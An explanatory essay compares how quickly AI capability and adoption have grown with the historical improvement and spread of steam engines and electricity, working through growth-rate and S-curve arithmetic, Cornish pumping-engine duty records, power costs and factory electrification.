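# How fast AI has progressed compared with steam power, electricity and the internet

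## What is being compared when AI is said to move faster than steam or the internet?

People usually compare the progress of artificial intelligence (AI) with that of steam power, electricity and the internet, including the computers behind it. All three changed how people work and how much an economy can produce, and they have long statistical records, such as the coal an engine burned, the horsepower a country installed and the share of people online. Modern AI has a much shorter record, a little over a decade by one count and under four years by another.

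Comparisons of AI with earlier technologies often make two claims that seem to conflict. The first is that AI has spread faster than anything before it. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* calls AI "the fastest-spreading technology in human history", and Microsoft's *Understanding global AI diffusion* (2025) bases this on more than 1.2 billion people having used AI tools in less than three years, a faster uptake than that of the internet, the personal computer or the smartphone. The second is that great technologies take decades to have much effect. In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2003), the economic historian Nicholas Crafts put the delay between James Watt's steam engine and its main boost to British productivity at about 80 years, and the delay for electricity in the United States at about 40.

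Both claims can be true, because Microsoft counted users and Crafts measured output per worker. Neither figure measures how well the machines worked, which improved at a different pace.

### Capability, diffusion and economic effect

Capability is what a technology can do, or how well, whether or not anyone uses it. Diffusion is its spread among people, firms or uses, and adoption is the share that has started using it by a given date. Economic effect is the change in output, usually per worker or per hour, that comes from using it.

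With steam, the gain in capability, widespread use and the peak effect on productivity growth came generations apart. Watt's engine, patented in 1769, needed about 12.5 pounds of coal for work that took the older design about 30, so by this measure one invention more than doubled capability. Yet on the figures Crafts used, steam did not match water as a source of power in Britain until 1830, and its contribution to productivity growth peaked between 1850 and 1870, at 0.38 percentage points a year.

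Forecasters routinely treat capability and diffusion separately. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023), a review of methods for extending technological trends, excluded all papers on adoption because its subject was how performance changes. With AI, there is also a gap between what a system can do in a test and what a product built on it does for a customer. In *AI as Normal Technology*, slides on the World Bank's website, Narayanan warns that evaluating an AI system does not show whether products are useful.

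Even for diffusion, which looks like the easiest of the three to measure, estimates depend on who is counted and what counts as use. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the adoption of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) at about 53 per cent within three years, based on a survey of Americans aged 18 to 64. The same report gives Microsoft's estimate for the United States as 28.3 per cent, little more than half the survey figure. Microsoft bases its estimate on usage data from its own software, adjusted for differences in devices and internet access.

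The figure of 1.2 billion includes everyone who has ever tried an AI tool, so it does not measure current use either. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) uses a stricter measure, the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the period studied. Infobae's *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026) reports that this share was 18.8 per cent worldwide in the second quarter of 2026.

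None of these counts measures how much each user does with the technology. In the surveys that Stanford HAI collected for 2025, 70 per cent of organisations used generative AI in at least one business function, but in nearly every function fewer than 10 per cent had deployed AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own). A firm where one department drafts emails with a chatbot and a firm that has rebuilt its operations around agents both count as adopters. This is one reason fast adoption need not affect the economy quickly. Stanford HAI finds measurable productivity gains in narrow tasks, but calls the evidence for whole economies "early and mixed".

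The claim about decades rests mainly on steam and electricity, and computers fit it less well. Crafts found that information and communications technology added 0.68 percentage points a year to American productivity growth in 1974–90, more than steam added to British productivity growth in any period. He thought the effect had come "quite fast". Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, takes this as a hint that AI may raise productivity sooner than earlier technologies did, though he judges AI's contribution so far to be modest. But electronic computers were about thirty years old by 1974, so how fast the effect came depends on the starting date chosen.

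### General-purpose technologies

Economists group steam, electricity and computing together as general-purpose technologies. Crafts uses a definition from Richard Lipsey and colleagues, in which such a technology has much room for improvement at first and comes to be widely used, and in many different ways. It also has strong complementarities, meaning it makes other inventions and investments more worthwhile. The electric motor, for example, gave factory owners a reason to redesign their buildings, and the redesign brought gains that the motor alone would not have.

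This definition partly implies a delay, because a technology with much room for improvement is rather poor when it first appears, and complementary inventions take time to arrive. Crafts says such a technology typically has a minimal effect on productivity at first, a large one after perhaps several decades, and a fading one as its potential runs out. He attributes steam's delay to the engines themselves. Low-pressure engines cost too much to run for most purposes, so few people bought them and the economy gained little. On this account, the 80 years reflect slow improvement in the technology at least as much as any slowness in society, and a technology that improved faster would not necessarily take as long.

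The definition also makes it hard to recognise a general-purpose technology early, because whether a technology "comes to be widely used" can only be known later. Microsoft's description of AI as the next general-purpose technology is therefore partly a forecast, as is Kishtainy's view that AI likely qualifies, in part because it may serve as a new method of invention.

### The four technologies and their usual starting dates

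In 1712 Thomas Newcomen built a steam engine that pumped water out of a coal mine near Dudley. It burned a lot of coal because it condensed steam by spraying cold water into the cylinder, which then had to be reheated on every stroke. Watt's 1769 patent covered a separate condenser, which let the cylinder stay hot. Many comparisons start with Watt, but starting with Newcomen lengthens the 80-year delay to nearly 140 years.

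The usual starting date for electricity is 1882, when Thomas Edison's companies opened power stations at Holborn Viaduct in London and Pearl Street in New York and sold current for lighting. Michael Faraday had already shown in 1831 how to turn motion into electric current.

The internet grew out of the ARPANET, a research network funded by the United States Department of Defense that linked its first computers in 1969. It remained largely a tool for researchers until the 1990s. Stanford HAI dates the mass-market internet from 1995, when the National Science Foundation retired its publicly funded network and commercial traffic could flow freely. It dates the personal computer from the IBM PC of 1981.

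AI research goes back to the 1950s, but deep learning, the approach behind today's systems, took off in 2012, when a program called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. OpenAI released ChatGPT, the first AI chatbot with a mass audience, in November 2022.

An AI model here means a very large mathematical function that takes in text, images or other data and returns an output. Its behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, which a computer sets during training. The computer runs the model on examples, measures how far its output is from the desired one, adjusts all the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in that process. It measures what the developers put in, but does not directly measure what the model can do.

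To measure what AI models can do, researchers test them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks such as mathematics problems or programming jobs. A model's score is usually the percentage of tasks it gets right. Because no score can exceed 100 per cent, scores flatten near the top even if models are still improving, and a score of 60 per cent can never double.

### Growth rates and doubling times

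The same trend can sound fast or slow depending on how one states it, so it helps to convert everything to one form. Suppose a quantity grows each year by a fraction *g*. After *T* years it has multiplied by (1 + *g*) to the power *T*. Setting this equal to 2 and taking natural logarithms gives the doubling time:

*T* = ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*)

A machine that improves by 20 per cent in a decade has a yearly growth factor of the tenth root of 1.2, or about 1.018. That is an improvement of about 1.8 per cent a year (slightly less than 2, because the gains compound), which gives a doubling time of about 38 years. Something that doubles every 89 days doubles about 4.1 times a year (365/89), so it grows about 17-fold in a year (2 to the power 4.1).

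| Growth per year | Doubling time | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8% | 38 years | 1.2-fold |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 2.6-fold |
| 41% | 2 years | 32-fold |
| 100% | 1 year | about 1,000-fold |
| about 1,600% | 89 days | about 2-trillion-fold |

The well-known shortcut for estimating doubling time, dividing 70 by the percentage growth rate, works for slow growth but fails badly for fast growth. For the bottom row, it would give 16 days.

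The bottom row also shows why a doubling time needs dates attached. A quantity that doubled every 89 days for a decade would grow about two-trillion-fold, which hardly any quantity could do, so the figure applies to a particular period and may or may not be a good guide to the next one. The most famous case of steady doubling was also first noticed over a short period. Tsai and colleagues recount that in 1965 Gordon Moore saw that the number of components on leading computer chips had roughly doubled every year since 1959, and he guessed that similar growth would last another decade or longer. A doubling time can also be calculated from any two points where the second is higher, even if all the growth between them came in a single jump.

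### S-curves and the 10-to-90 time

Adoption cannot double forever, because a population has only so many people in it. It tends instead to follow an S-curve, which starts slowly, speeds up and levels off. The usual formula is the logistic curve:

*S*(*t*) = *L* / (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *t*₀)))

Here *S* is the share that has adopted by time *t*, *L* is the final share, *t*₀ is the moment when adoption reaches half of *L*, and *k* sets the steepness. To compare two technologies one can ask how long each took to get from 10 to 90 per cent of its final share. At 10 per cent the exponential term in the formula equals 9, which happens at *t*₀ − ln 9/*k*. At 90 per cent it equals 1/9, which happens at *t*₀ + ln 9/*k*. The difference is 2 ln 9/*k*, which is the same as

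10-to-90 time = ln 81 / *k* ≈ 4.4 / *k*

If adoption follows a logistic curve with growth rate *k*, it takes 22 years to rise from 10% to 90% of its final level when *k* is 0.2 per year, and about 9 years when *k* is 0.5. Early growth is almost exactly exponential, with a doubling time of ln 2/*k*, so the 10-to-90 time is about 6.3 early doubling times. A technology whose users double every year at the start should therefore take a little over six years to go from 10% to 90%, provided that the logistic curve fits.

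The logistic curve may not fit, because it is symmetrical, with a slowdown that mirrors the take-off. Tsai and colleagues describe another common S-curve, the Gompertz, which is steepest before the halfway mark and takes longer over the second half than the first.

The bigger difficulty is *L*, the final share, which nobody knows while a technology is still spreading. The early part of the curve is almost no guide to it. If 90 per cent of the world's working-age people will eventually use generative AI, then 18.8 per cent is about a fifth of the way. If use settles at 30 per cent, the world is already past the midpoint. Historians can calculate 10-to-90 times for steam, electricity and the early internet because those curves are more or less finished, but for AI they can only assume a ceiling.

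### What a logarithmic axis shows and hides

Charts of technological progress often have a logarithmic vertical axis, on which equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 1,000 to 10,000. Growth at a constant rate appears as a straight line. A steeper line means a shorter doubling time, and a bend means the growth rate has changed. On an ordinary axis, steady exponential growth looks flat for most of its course and then seems to shoot up at the end, wherever the chart ends.

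Logarithmic charts obscure absolute amounts. Crafts lists 5,000 steam horsepower in Britain in 1760 and 35,000 in 1800, a sevenfold rise. Between 1870 and 1907 the total rose from about 2.1 million to 9.7 million, less than fivefold. On a logarithmic chart the earlier rise looks larger, though it added 30,000 horsepower and the later one added 7.6 million. Large errors also look small. On an axis that covers a millionfold range, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of two is off by only a twentieth of the chart's height. A logarithmic axis also makes sense only for quantities with a true zero, such as horsepower or users, because "twice as much" has no meaning on a scale without one.

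## How fast did steam engines improve, and how fast did they spread?

Early steam engines mostly pumped water out of mines, so their owners could judge them by how much water they raised for the coal they burned. The usual measure was duty, the number of pounds of water an engine could raise one foot by burning a bushel of coal. An engine with a duty of 10 million could raise 100,000 pounds of water 100 feet on one bushel.

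*The Making of Steam Power Technology* (Nuvolari, 2004) gives two rules of thumb for converting duty into other measures. An engine with a duty of *n* million turned roughly 0.15*n* per cent of the heat in its coal into useful work and burned about 170/*n* pounds of coal per horsepower-hour (the work one horsepower does in an hour). In 1769 the engineer John Smeaton found that fifteen engines around Newcastle had an average duty of 5.59 million. By these rules, they burned about 30 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour and wasted more than 99 per cent of the heat.

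### Why early engines wasted fuel, and what changed

Newcomen's engine had a rocking beam with a heavy pump rod hanging from one end and a piston from the other. The weight of the rod pulled the piston up while steam from the boiler filled the cylinder below it. A jet of cold water then condensed the steam and left a partial vacuum, so atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down and raised the rod. Reheating the cylinder after each jet wasted a lot of coal. Owners of coal mines could accept this because they had cheap coal at hand, but it mattered far more in Cornwall, where coal for the tin and copper mines had to come by sea.

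Smeaton kept Newcomen's principle and looked for better proportions. He changed one part at a time on an experimental engine at his house and worked out how large each part should be for a given power. An engine he built in 1772 reached a duty of 9.45 million, about 70 per cent above the Newcastle average.

Watt also started with small adjustments, but found that saving coal reduced the engine's power. The cylinder had to stay hot to save coal, but some of the injected water then boiled, because water boils at a low temperature in a partial vacuum, and the new steam spoiled the vacuum. His separate condenser, conceived in 1765, solved this by condensing the used steam in a second vessel. Watt's first full-size engines followed only in 1776, partly because they needed more accurate parts than Newcomen's. They reached a duty of 21.6 million, nearly four times the Newcastle average.

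Steam still left the cylinder with much of its pressure unused. In 1782 Watt patented a remedy called expansive working, in which the inlet valve closes early in the stroke and the steam already inside pushes the piston the rest of the way as it expands. This saved little coal at the low pressures Watt used. High-pressure steam would have saved more, but Watt feared that exploding boilers would discredit steam power. Other engineers had little freedom to try it until his main patent expired in 1800.

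Around 1811 the Cornish engineer Richard Trevithick designed a boiler that could hold steam at about 40 pounds per square inch, and in 1812 he built the first "Cornish engine". This was essentially Watt's pumping engine with high-pressure steam and an early cut-off, in some cases after only a tenth of the stroke. It saved a great deal of coal, and at the time nobody could explain why. The French engineer Sadi Carnot found the reason in 1824: an engine's output depends on how far the temperature falls between boiler and condenser, and steam at higher pressure is hotter. In modern terms, no engine can turn more than this fraction of its heat into work:

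(*T*₁ − *T*₀) / *T*₁

Here *T*₁ and *T*₀ are the absolute temperatures of the boiler and the condenser. With a condenser at 40°C, the limit is about 16 per cent for steam at 100°C and about 25 per cent for steam at 142°C, roughly the temperature Trevithick's boiler supplied. Hardly any engineers read Carnot, and the Cornish gains came from trial and error.

A compound engine expands steam in two or more cylinders in turn. When steam expands a long way in a single cylinder, it cools the walls, and some of the steam that enters next condenses on them. With two cylinders, each changes temperature less, so less steam condenses. Jonathan Hornblower patented a two-cylinder engine in 1781, and Arthur Woolf patented one for higher pressures in 1804. But compounding only saves fuel above about 60 pounds per square inch, a higher pressure than Cornish engines used. In 1825, a Woolf engine and a single-cylinder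 engine at the same Cornish mine both did about 42 million foot-pounds of work per bushel of coal. The mines then gave up Woolf's design because it cost more to build and maintain.

Compounding returned in the 1840s and 1850s, first in mills and then at sea, where saving coal also left more room for cargo. According to *The Pursuit of Efficiency and the Science of Steam*, a typical ocean steamship of the mid-1860s burned five pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, and by about 1890 an engine that expanded its steam in three stages could run on one and a half. At that rate, efficiency rose by about 5 per cent a year and doubled in 14 years. This probably overstates the improvement, because it compares a good engine of 1890 with an ordinary one of the 1860s.

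In 1849 the American George Corliss patented a valve gear that saved coal in another way. In his engine the governor, which kept the speed steady, controlled exactly when in each stroke the valve shut off the steam. The engine therefore made better use of expansion and lost less pressure in the valves and passages. It also ran very evenly when the load changed. Duty does not measure this evenness, which could matter as much to a mill owner as the coal bill.

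### Lean's monthly reports

The most detailed record of these improvements comes from Cornwall. In 1811 a group of mine owners put Joel Lean in charge of inspecting their pumping engines and publishing the results every month. For each engine he calculated

duty = (weight of water per stroke × length of pump stroke × number of strokes) / bushels of coal

A mechanical counter recorded the strokes, and only the reporter had the key to its lock. The coal figure came from the mine's accounts. Lean calculated the weight of the water from the size of the pumps, which gave too high a figure if a pump leaked or did not fill. When engineers later checked three engines, the water weighed about 4, 7.6 and 13.5 per cent less than calculated. Errors like these inflate the reported duty, but they hardly affect its growth rate if they stay about the same from year to year.

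The average duty in Lean's reports rose from 19.3 million for 21 engines in 1812 to 48.7 million for 61 engines in 1838. This 2.52-fold increase over 26 years amounts to growth of about 3.6 per cent a year, with a doubling time of a little over 19 years. The highest duty reported for any engine rose faster, from 26.4 million in 1813 to 84.2 million in 1838, doubling in about 15 years.

The reports themselves probably led to some of this improvement. An engine at Stray Park, built by Watt's firm, had a duty of 16 million when Lean first reported on it in 1811 and 32 million three years later. The reports let engineers compare one another's designs, and some mines paid a bonus for high duty.

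Bonuses also gave people a reason to cheat, and many engineers outside Cornwall did not believe the figures. In 1838 G. H. Palmer argued that no steam engine could exceed 44 million, which was less than Lean's average for that year, but he relied on the theory of heat then current, which was wrong. John Taylor, who ran several Cornish mines, answered the sceptics by pointing to his account books, which showed the money saved on coal. He was hardly neutral, but Nuvolari notes that other competent observers with first-hand experience of the method also thought the estimates reliable.

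The choice of 1812 as a starting point matters more than any of these errors. *The Cornish Pumping Engine* gives an average of 19.57 million for seventeen of Watt's engines in Cornwall in 1793, though no authenticated report supports the figure. In 1798, when a committee tested 23 engines to settle a dispute, the average was 15.78 million. The best engine, at Herland, reached 27 million, and Watt thought it could not be improved. So Cornish engines were no better in 1812 than in 1793. From 1793 to 1838, duty grew by 2 per cent a year and took 34 years to double. From the low point of 1798, it took about 25 years.

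Smeaton's 1779 survey of Newcomen engines in Cornwall, which found an average duty of 7.1 million, is a better baseline than Newcastle in 1769. From 1779 to 1838, duty doubled about every 21 years. Starting from Newcastle would give a ninefold rise by 1838, but the coal was different. A bushel is a measure of volume, and a bushel of Newcastle coal weighed 84 pounds, while a bushel of the high-quality Welsh coal used in Cornish mines weighed about 94, so a Cornish engine got more fuel per bushel. Mine owners in Cornwall also paid far more for coal and had a stronger reason to save it.

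The choice of end date also makes the improvement look greater, because average duty peaked in the early 1840s and then declined for decades, as copper mining contracted and fewer owners had their engines reported. The reports never covered every engine. They included about 40 per cent of the pumping engines counted in an 1838 census of Cornish mines, and they over-represented large engines, whose owners had the most coal to save.

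Physics also limited how efficient steam engines could become. By the rule of thumb above, the average Cornish engine of 1838 turned about 7 per cent of its heat into work. If duty had kept growing by 3.6 per cent a year, that share would have reached 100 per cent around 1912, which is impossible, so gains in fuel efficiency had to slow long before then.

### Coal and cost over the long run

Cornwall was ahead of the rest of Britain, so its record is a poor guide to the average engine. Crafts gives a longer but cruder series for the whole country. Watt's engine cut coal use from about 30 pounds per horsepower-hour to 12.5. High pressure cut it to 5 in the mid-nineteenth century, and very high pressure cut it to 2 in the early twentieth. (Crafts's working paper prints "per year" but must mean per hour, because dividing 170 by the Newcastle duty of 5.59 gives 30 pounds per horsepower-hour.)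 Efficiency therefore improved by about 2 per cent a year between 1769 and 1907, a rate that doubles it every 35 years.

The best Cornish engine of 1835, with a duty of 91.7 million, already burned only about 2 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour. On this comparison, the best pumping engines were some seventy years ahead of the national series. This raises the question of why engine owners elsewhere in the country did not copy them.

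Lancashire's cotton mills were slow to adopt high-pressure steam engines partly because coal was cheap there. Cotton machinery also needed smooth rotary motion, and the Cornish engine's way of saving fuel made its stroke very uneven. The economic historian Nick von Tunzelmann calculated that around 1835 a high-pressure mill engine would pay for itself only where coal cost more than 12 shillings a ton, and northern coal cost less than that. By 1841 cheap coal no longer justified the delay. That year the Lancashire engine-builder Benjamin Hick offered a low-pressure engine that burned 14 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour and a compound engine that burned 5. With boilers, the 40-horsepower versions cost £1,200 and £1,450 respectively. Nuvolari calculates that the compound engine was worth the extra £250 even with coal at little more than a shilling a ton, less than the poorest coal cost at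 the pithead. He attributes the remaining delay largely to engineers' attachment to the low-pressure designs they knew.

A mill owner cared about the whole cost of power, including the engine, its boiler and the men who tended it. Crafts estimates the yearly cost of one steam horsepower, in the prices of the time:

| Year | Yearly cost of one horsepower |
|---|---|
| 1760 | £33.5 |
| 1800 | £20.4 |
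| 1830 | £20.4 |
| 1850 | £13.4 |
| 1870 | £8.0 |
| 1910 | £4.0 |

The figures from 1800 onward describe a textile mill in a district with cheap coal, such as Manchester. The 1760 figure is for a Newcomen engine at a mine, because mills did not yet use steam engines in this way.

Over the whole period the cost of steam power halved about every 49 years on average, but the rate varied widely. The cost did not fall between 1800 and 1830, and because prices in general were dropping, steam power became more expensive relative to other things. Yet in Cornwall average duty (the work an engine did per bushel of coal) more than doubled between 1812 and 1830. The cost of steam power fell fastest between 1850 and 1870, at a rate that would halve it in about 27 years. The economic historian Jeremy Atack found that in the United States the yearly cost of a steam horsepower fell by just over 80 per cent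 between the 1820s and the 1890s, or by half roughly every 30 years.

The different measures give these rates:

| Measure | Period | Improvement per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best duty in Lean's reports | 1813–38 | 4.7% | 15 years |
| Average duty, Cornwall | 1812–38 | 3.6% | 19 years |
| Average duty, Cornwall | 1793–1838 | 2.0% | 34 years |
| Work per pound of coal, Britain | 1769–1907 | 2.0% | 35 years |
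| Power per pound sterling, cheap-coal district | 1760–1910 | 1.4% | 49 years |

The bottom row is perhaps the most relevant to how fast steam could spread, because it comes closest to measuring what a buyer got for his money. It also shows the slowest improvement. Crafts remarks that the age of steam had no equivalent of Moore's Law, and even the top row supports this.

### How long steam took to overtake water

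The main source on the spread of steam is a table by the historian John Kanefsky, which Crafts reproduces. It gives the horsepower of steam engines, waterwheels and windmills in Britain, and leaves out animals and internal combustion engines. The last column here is calculated from the other three.

| Year | Steam | Water | Wind | Steam's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760 | 5,000 | 70,000 | 10,000 | 6% |
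| 1800 | 35,000 | 120,000 | 15,000 | 21% |
| 1830 | 160,000 | 160,000 | 20,000 | 47% |
| 1870 | 2,060,000 | 230,000 | 10,000 | 90% |
| 1907 | 9,659,000 | 178,000 | 5,000 | 98% |

The years when steam reached 10 and 90 per cent fall between these dates and have to be estimated. If a share *s* follows a logistic curve towards 100 per cent, the logarithm of *s*/(1 − *s*) rises in a straight line. Drawing straight lines between the known points on that scale puts the 10 per cent mark at about 1776 and the 90 per cent mark at about 1871, a 10-to-90 time of about 95 years. With only five known dates, this could easily be off by several years. Crafts also cites a lower estimate for 1870, of 1.67 million horsepower actually in use, which would move the 90 per cent mark to about 1875.

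Steam power grew faster than its share of all power might suggest. Steam horsepower doubled about every 14 years between 1760 and 1830, every 11 years between 1830 and 1870, and every 17 years after that. Its share rose more slowly because steam started from almost nothing and water power was growing too, more than tripling in Britain between 1760 and 1870. Measured as a percentage of the steam horsepower in use in 1907, instead of as a share of all power, steam went from 10 to 90 per cent between about 1858 and 1904, which is 46 years rather than 95. The 1907 end point is arbitrary, since that is where the table stops, but many adoption figures for other technologies also rest on a convenient end point.

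Water power lasted so long mainly because it was cheap. A waterwheel burns no coal, and in many places steam power, at £20 a year per horsepower, was no cheaper. The first steam engines were also bad at turning machinery, because Newcomen's piston moved too unevenly. Some mill owners used one to pump water back up to a reservoir to drive a waterwheel again, which lost energy in both machines. Watt's rotary engine of the 1780s could drive a mill directly, but its running costs were still high. High-pressure engines became economical in textile mills only in the 1840s, once boilers could withstand the pressure. Even in 1870, mining and cotton accounted for almost half of all steam power, and agriculture hardly used it.

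In the United States, steam overtook water later, in the 1860s. Atack's calculations show that the cost of water power fell quickly there during the nineteenth century. The cost of steam fell faster, but because water power was also getting cheaper, steam did not become the cheaper source for manufacturers in most locations until the 1850s.

Existing steam engines slowed the spread of better ones. Between 1775 and 1800, British builders put up 479 of Watt's engines and 616 of the older types, mostly Newcomen's, although Watt's used far less coal. Watt's engine cost more to build, so it saved money overall only where coal was expensive. Von Tunzelmann estimated that a mill owner buying a new rotary engine should have chosen Watt's if coal cost more than about 7 shillings and 10 pence a ton. For an owner who already had a working Newcomen engine, replacing it was worthwhile only if coal cost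 more than 14 shillings a ton, because the old engine was already paid for.

Even so, Watt's engine spread faster than Newcomen's had. Nuvolari fitted logistic curves to the numbers of engines built in each county up to 1800. The average steepness, *k*, was 0.07 a year for Newcomen's engine and 0.26 for Watt's. The formula 4.4/*k* implies that Newcomen's engine took about 63 years to go from 10% to 90% of its final level, and Watt's about 17. This is some evidence that a better machine spreads faster, though by the time Watt's engine arrived, the country already had engine-builders and customers who knew what steam could do.

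The exact numbers are less reliable, because nobody in 1800 knew how many engines each county would eventually have. Nuvolari tried a range of totals for each county and kept the one that fitted best. For Lancashire, the best fit implied that the Watt engines built there by 1800, 74 in all, were only 5 per cent of an eventual total of nearly 1,500.

### Railways

Steam spread much faster on railways than in stationary engines. The first major line, between Liverpool and Manchester, opened in 1830. A little over twenty years later, in the early 1850s, Britain had about 7,000 miles of railway, 35 per cent of the roughly 20,000 miles it eventually reached. Stationary engines did not supply 35 per cent of Britain's power until around 1818, about fifty years after Watt's patent and more than a century after Newcomen's first engine.

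Two mileage figures are too few to calculate a 10-to-90 time, but railway capital also grew quickly. Crafts estimates that railway capital per worker grew by 22.8 per cent a year between 1830 and 1850, doubling in under three and a half years. It started from almost nothing, and growth slowed to 5.9 per cent a year over the next two decades. By 1855 railway capital was worth 30 per cent of a year's national output.

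Traffic kept growing after the main routes were in place. Trains ran about 60 million miles a year in the early 1850s, 200 million by the mid-1870s and a little over 400 million by 1910. Better track, brakes and signals let companies run more and faster trains on the same lines. Route mileage alone therefore makes the spread of railways look more complete in the 1850s than it was.

Dating railways from 1830 also leaves out most of the work that made them possible. Engineers had been improving the steam engine for 118 years by the time the Liverpool and Manchester line opened that year. A locomotive has to carry its own engine, and Newcomen's and Watt's engines were too big and heavy for that. Trevithick's compact high-pressure engine of about 1800 had no heavy beam or condenser, but it burned about a quarter more coal than Watt's.

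## How fast did electricity improve, and how fast did it spread?

Unlike a railway engine, a power station can supply power by wire to a lamp or motor miles away. One can therefore measure electricity's progress at the power station, at the customer's meter or at the lamp, and the rates differ a good deal.

### Power stations and the price of current

A coal-fired power station is a steam engine with a generator attached, so its efficiency continues the record of the Cornish pumps. *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* (Devine, 1982) puts the efficiency gain in American electricity generation at more than fourfold between 1905 and 1955. That is at least 2.8 per cent a year, which doubles efficiency in 25 years or less. The efficiency of British steam engines rose about 2 per cent a year before 1907, and that of the average Cornish engine rose 3.6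 per cent a year in its best decades. The gains in generating efficiency continued until the late 1960s and then stopped.

The main new machine in the stations was the steam turbine, in which steam spins a wheel of blades instead of pushing a piston. Turbines turn much faster than piston engines, so they can drive cheaper generators, and a turbine's cost per horsepower falls steeply with size. By about 1917 turbines had replaced piston engines as the main source of power in American utilities.

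What customers paid depended on how much power they needed. In an 1891 lecture, the engineer Louis Bell gave $6 a month per horsepower as a common charge for running a motor, which Devine converts to about 2.5 cents a kilowatt-hour (the energy a 1,000-watt device uses in an hour). This was a bargain for a small workshop, because a steam engine of 5 to 10 horsepower burned 7 to 10 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, while one of 500 to 1,000 horsepower could run on 1.5. The small engine also needed a man to tend the fire, and Bell estimated that the man's daily wage would buy five horsepower of current.

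For a large mill the same price was a poor deal. It comes to $72 a year, or about £15 at the exchange rate of the time, excluding the motor. Crafts's figures for a British mill with cheap coal suggest that a steam horsepower cost between £5 and £6 a year around 1890, with everything included. American costs differed, but a gap that wide helps explain why big users kept their engines.

David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, date the change to 1914–17, when regional utilities' rates fell substantially relative to other prices. They attribute the fall to larger stations and wider networks. Inflation probably helped too, because other prices rose steeply between 1915 and 1920, so even an unchanged regulated rate would have fallen relative to them.

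### The price of light

A kilowatt-hour also produced more light as bulbs improved, which the price of electricity doesn't reflect. In *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality* (1994), the economist William Nordhaus therefore estimated the price of light itself.

His unit was the lumen-hour. A lumen measures how much visible light a source gives out, and a lumen-hour is one lumen for one hour. A 60-watt filament bulb gives 860 lumens, so it produces 1,000 lumen-hours in about 70 minutes. If current costs *p* per kilowatt-hour and a lamp gives *e* lumens per watt, one kilowatt-hour yields 1,000*e* lumen-hours, and so

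price of 1,000 lumen-hours = *p* / *e*

If electricity costs 2.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, 1,000 lumen-hours of light cost about 1 cent with an 1883 bulb and less than 0.2 cents with a 1990 filament bulb. A price index that tracks only the price of electricity would show no change.

Conventional price indexes also miss the gains from switching to a new kind of lighting. They track the prices of what households buy, such as candles, lamp oil, gas or electricity. When a new product arrives, statisticians typically add it at its current price and track it from there, so the index leaves out the extra light that a dollar bought at the time of the switch. Nordhaus found that traditional indexes had overstated the growth in the price of light by a factor of between 900 and 1,600 since the start of the nineteenth century, or by more than 3.5 per cent a year over roughly 190 years.

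Human Progress' *Lighting Costs Near Nothing Now* gives some of the lamp efficiencies behind his estimate:

| Light source | Lumens per watt |
|---|---|
| Sesame-oil lamp | 0.06 |
| Spermaceti candle | 0.10 |
| Whale-oil lamp | 0.13 |
| Early town gas lamp | 0.25 |
| Electric filament bulb, 1883 | 2.6 |
| Electric filament bulb, 1990 | 14.2 |
| Compact fluorescent bulb, 1992 | 68.3 |

If a power station of 1883 turned 10 per cent of its heat into electricity, which would have been good for the time, the first electric bulb gave about as much light per unit of fuel as the gas lamp. The bulb looks ten times as efficient because the figures for bulbs count only the electricity they use and leave out the heat lost at the power station.

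The efficiency of filament bulbs then rose by only 1.6 per cent a year, a rate that doubles it in 44 years. If the series ends with the compact fluorescent bulb of 1992 instead, the rate is 3 per cent a year and the doubling time is 23 years. The whole difference comes from the switch to compact fluorescents, which were nearly five times as efficient as filament bulbs, and few homes had made that switch by 1992.

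The same jump raises the figure for the whole period. AIER, an American economics institute, cites a 900-fold gain in lighting efficiency between 1800 and 1992, or a doubling about every 20 years. If the period ends with the filament bulb of 1990, the gain is less than 190-fold and the doubling time is 25 years.

Part of the fall in the price of light came before power stations began selling electricity. According to AIER, 1,000 lumen-hours of light took over 6 hours of labour to buy around 1820, and 1.1 hours in the 1860s.

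### From shafts to separate motors

Lighting was the first big use of electricity, but economists have studied electricity's effect on factories more. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how American factories worked before they had electric power. A single steam engine or waterwheel turned long iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling of each floor. Belts connected these line shafts to shorter shafts, and those to the machines, which had to stand in parallel rows. The whole system ran all day, however few machines were in use. Estimates of the share of the engine's power needed just to turn the shafts range from about a third to three-quarters. When a line shaft broke, work stopped in the whole room.

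The first electric motors left the shafts and belts in place. Few motors exceeded one horsepower until 1885, when Frank Sprague introduced a reliable larger one. Some owners then replaced their engine with motors. At the Ponemah textile mill in Connecticut, a visitor in 1895 found one motor in the basement driving 1,200 looms through shafts and belts. The mill's owners had gained cheap power from a dam upriver, but work on the floor did not change. One shoe factory in Maine used this arrangement until 1962.

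A second arrangement, group drive, gave each cluster of machines its own motor and a short shaft. The General Electric plant at Schenectady, New York, probably the first large example, had 43 motors in about 40 departments. Factories could now switch off the motors in idle departments, and a typical factory used 20 to 25 per cent less coal. But fuel or purchased current made up only 0.5 to 3 per cent of the cost of making most goods, so the saving was at most about 0.75 per cent of total cost.

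Unit drive put a motor on every machine and removed the shafts altogether. Managers could place machines in the order of the work, and cranes could use the clear space overhead. Roofs no longer had to carry the weight of the shafting. David and Wright describe how this allowed lighter, single-storey buildings in which materials moved in a line from one machine to the next.

In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised manufacturers' reports that electric drive often raised output by 20 or 30 per cent with the same floor space, machinery and workers. These manufacturers had chosen to convert and were willing to talk about it, so the average factory probably gained less, but even a tenth of the reported gain would have been worth more than the coal.

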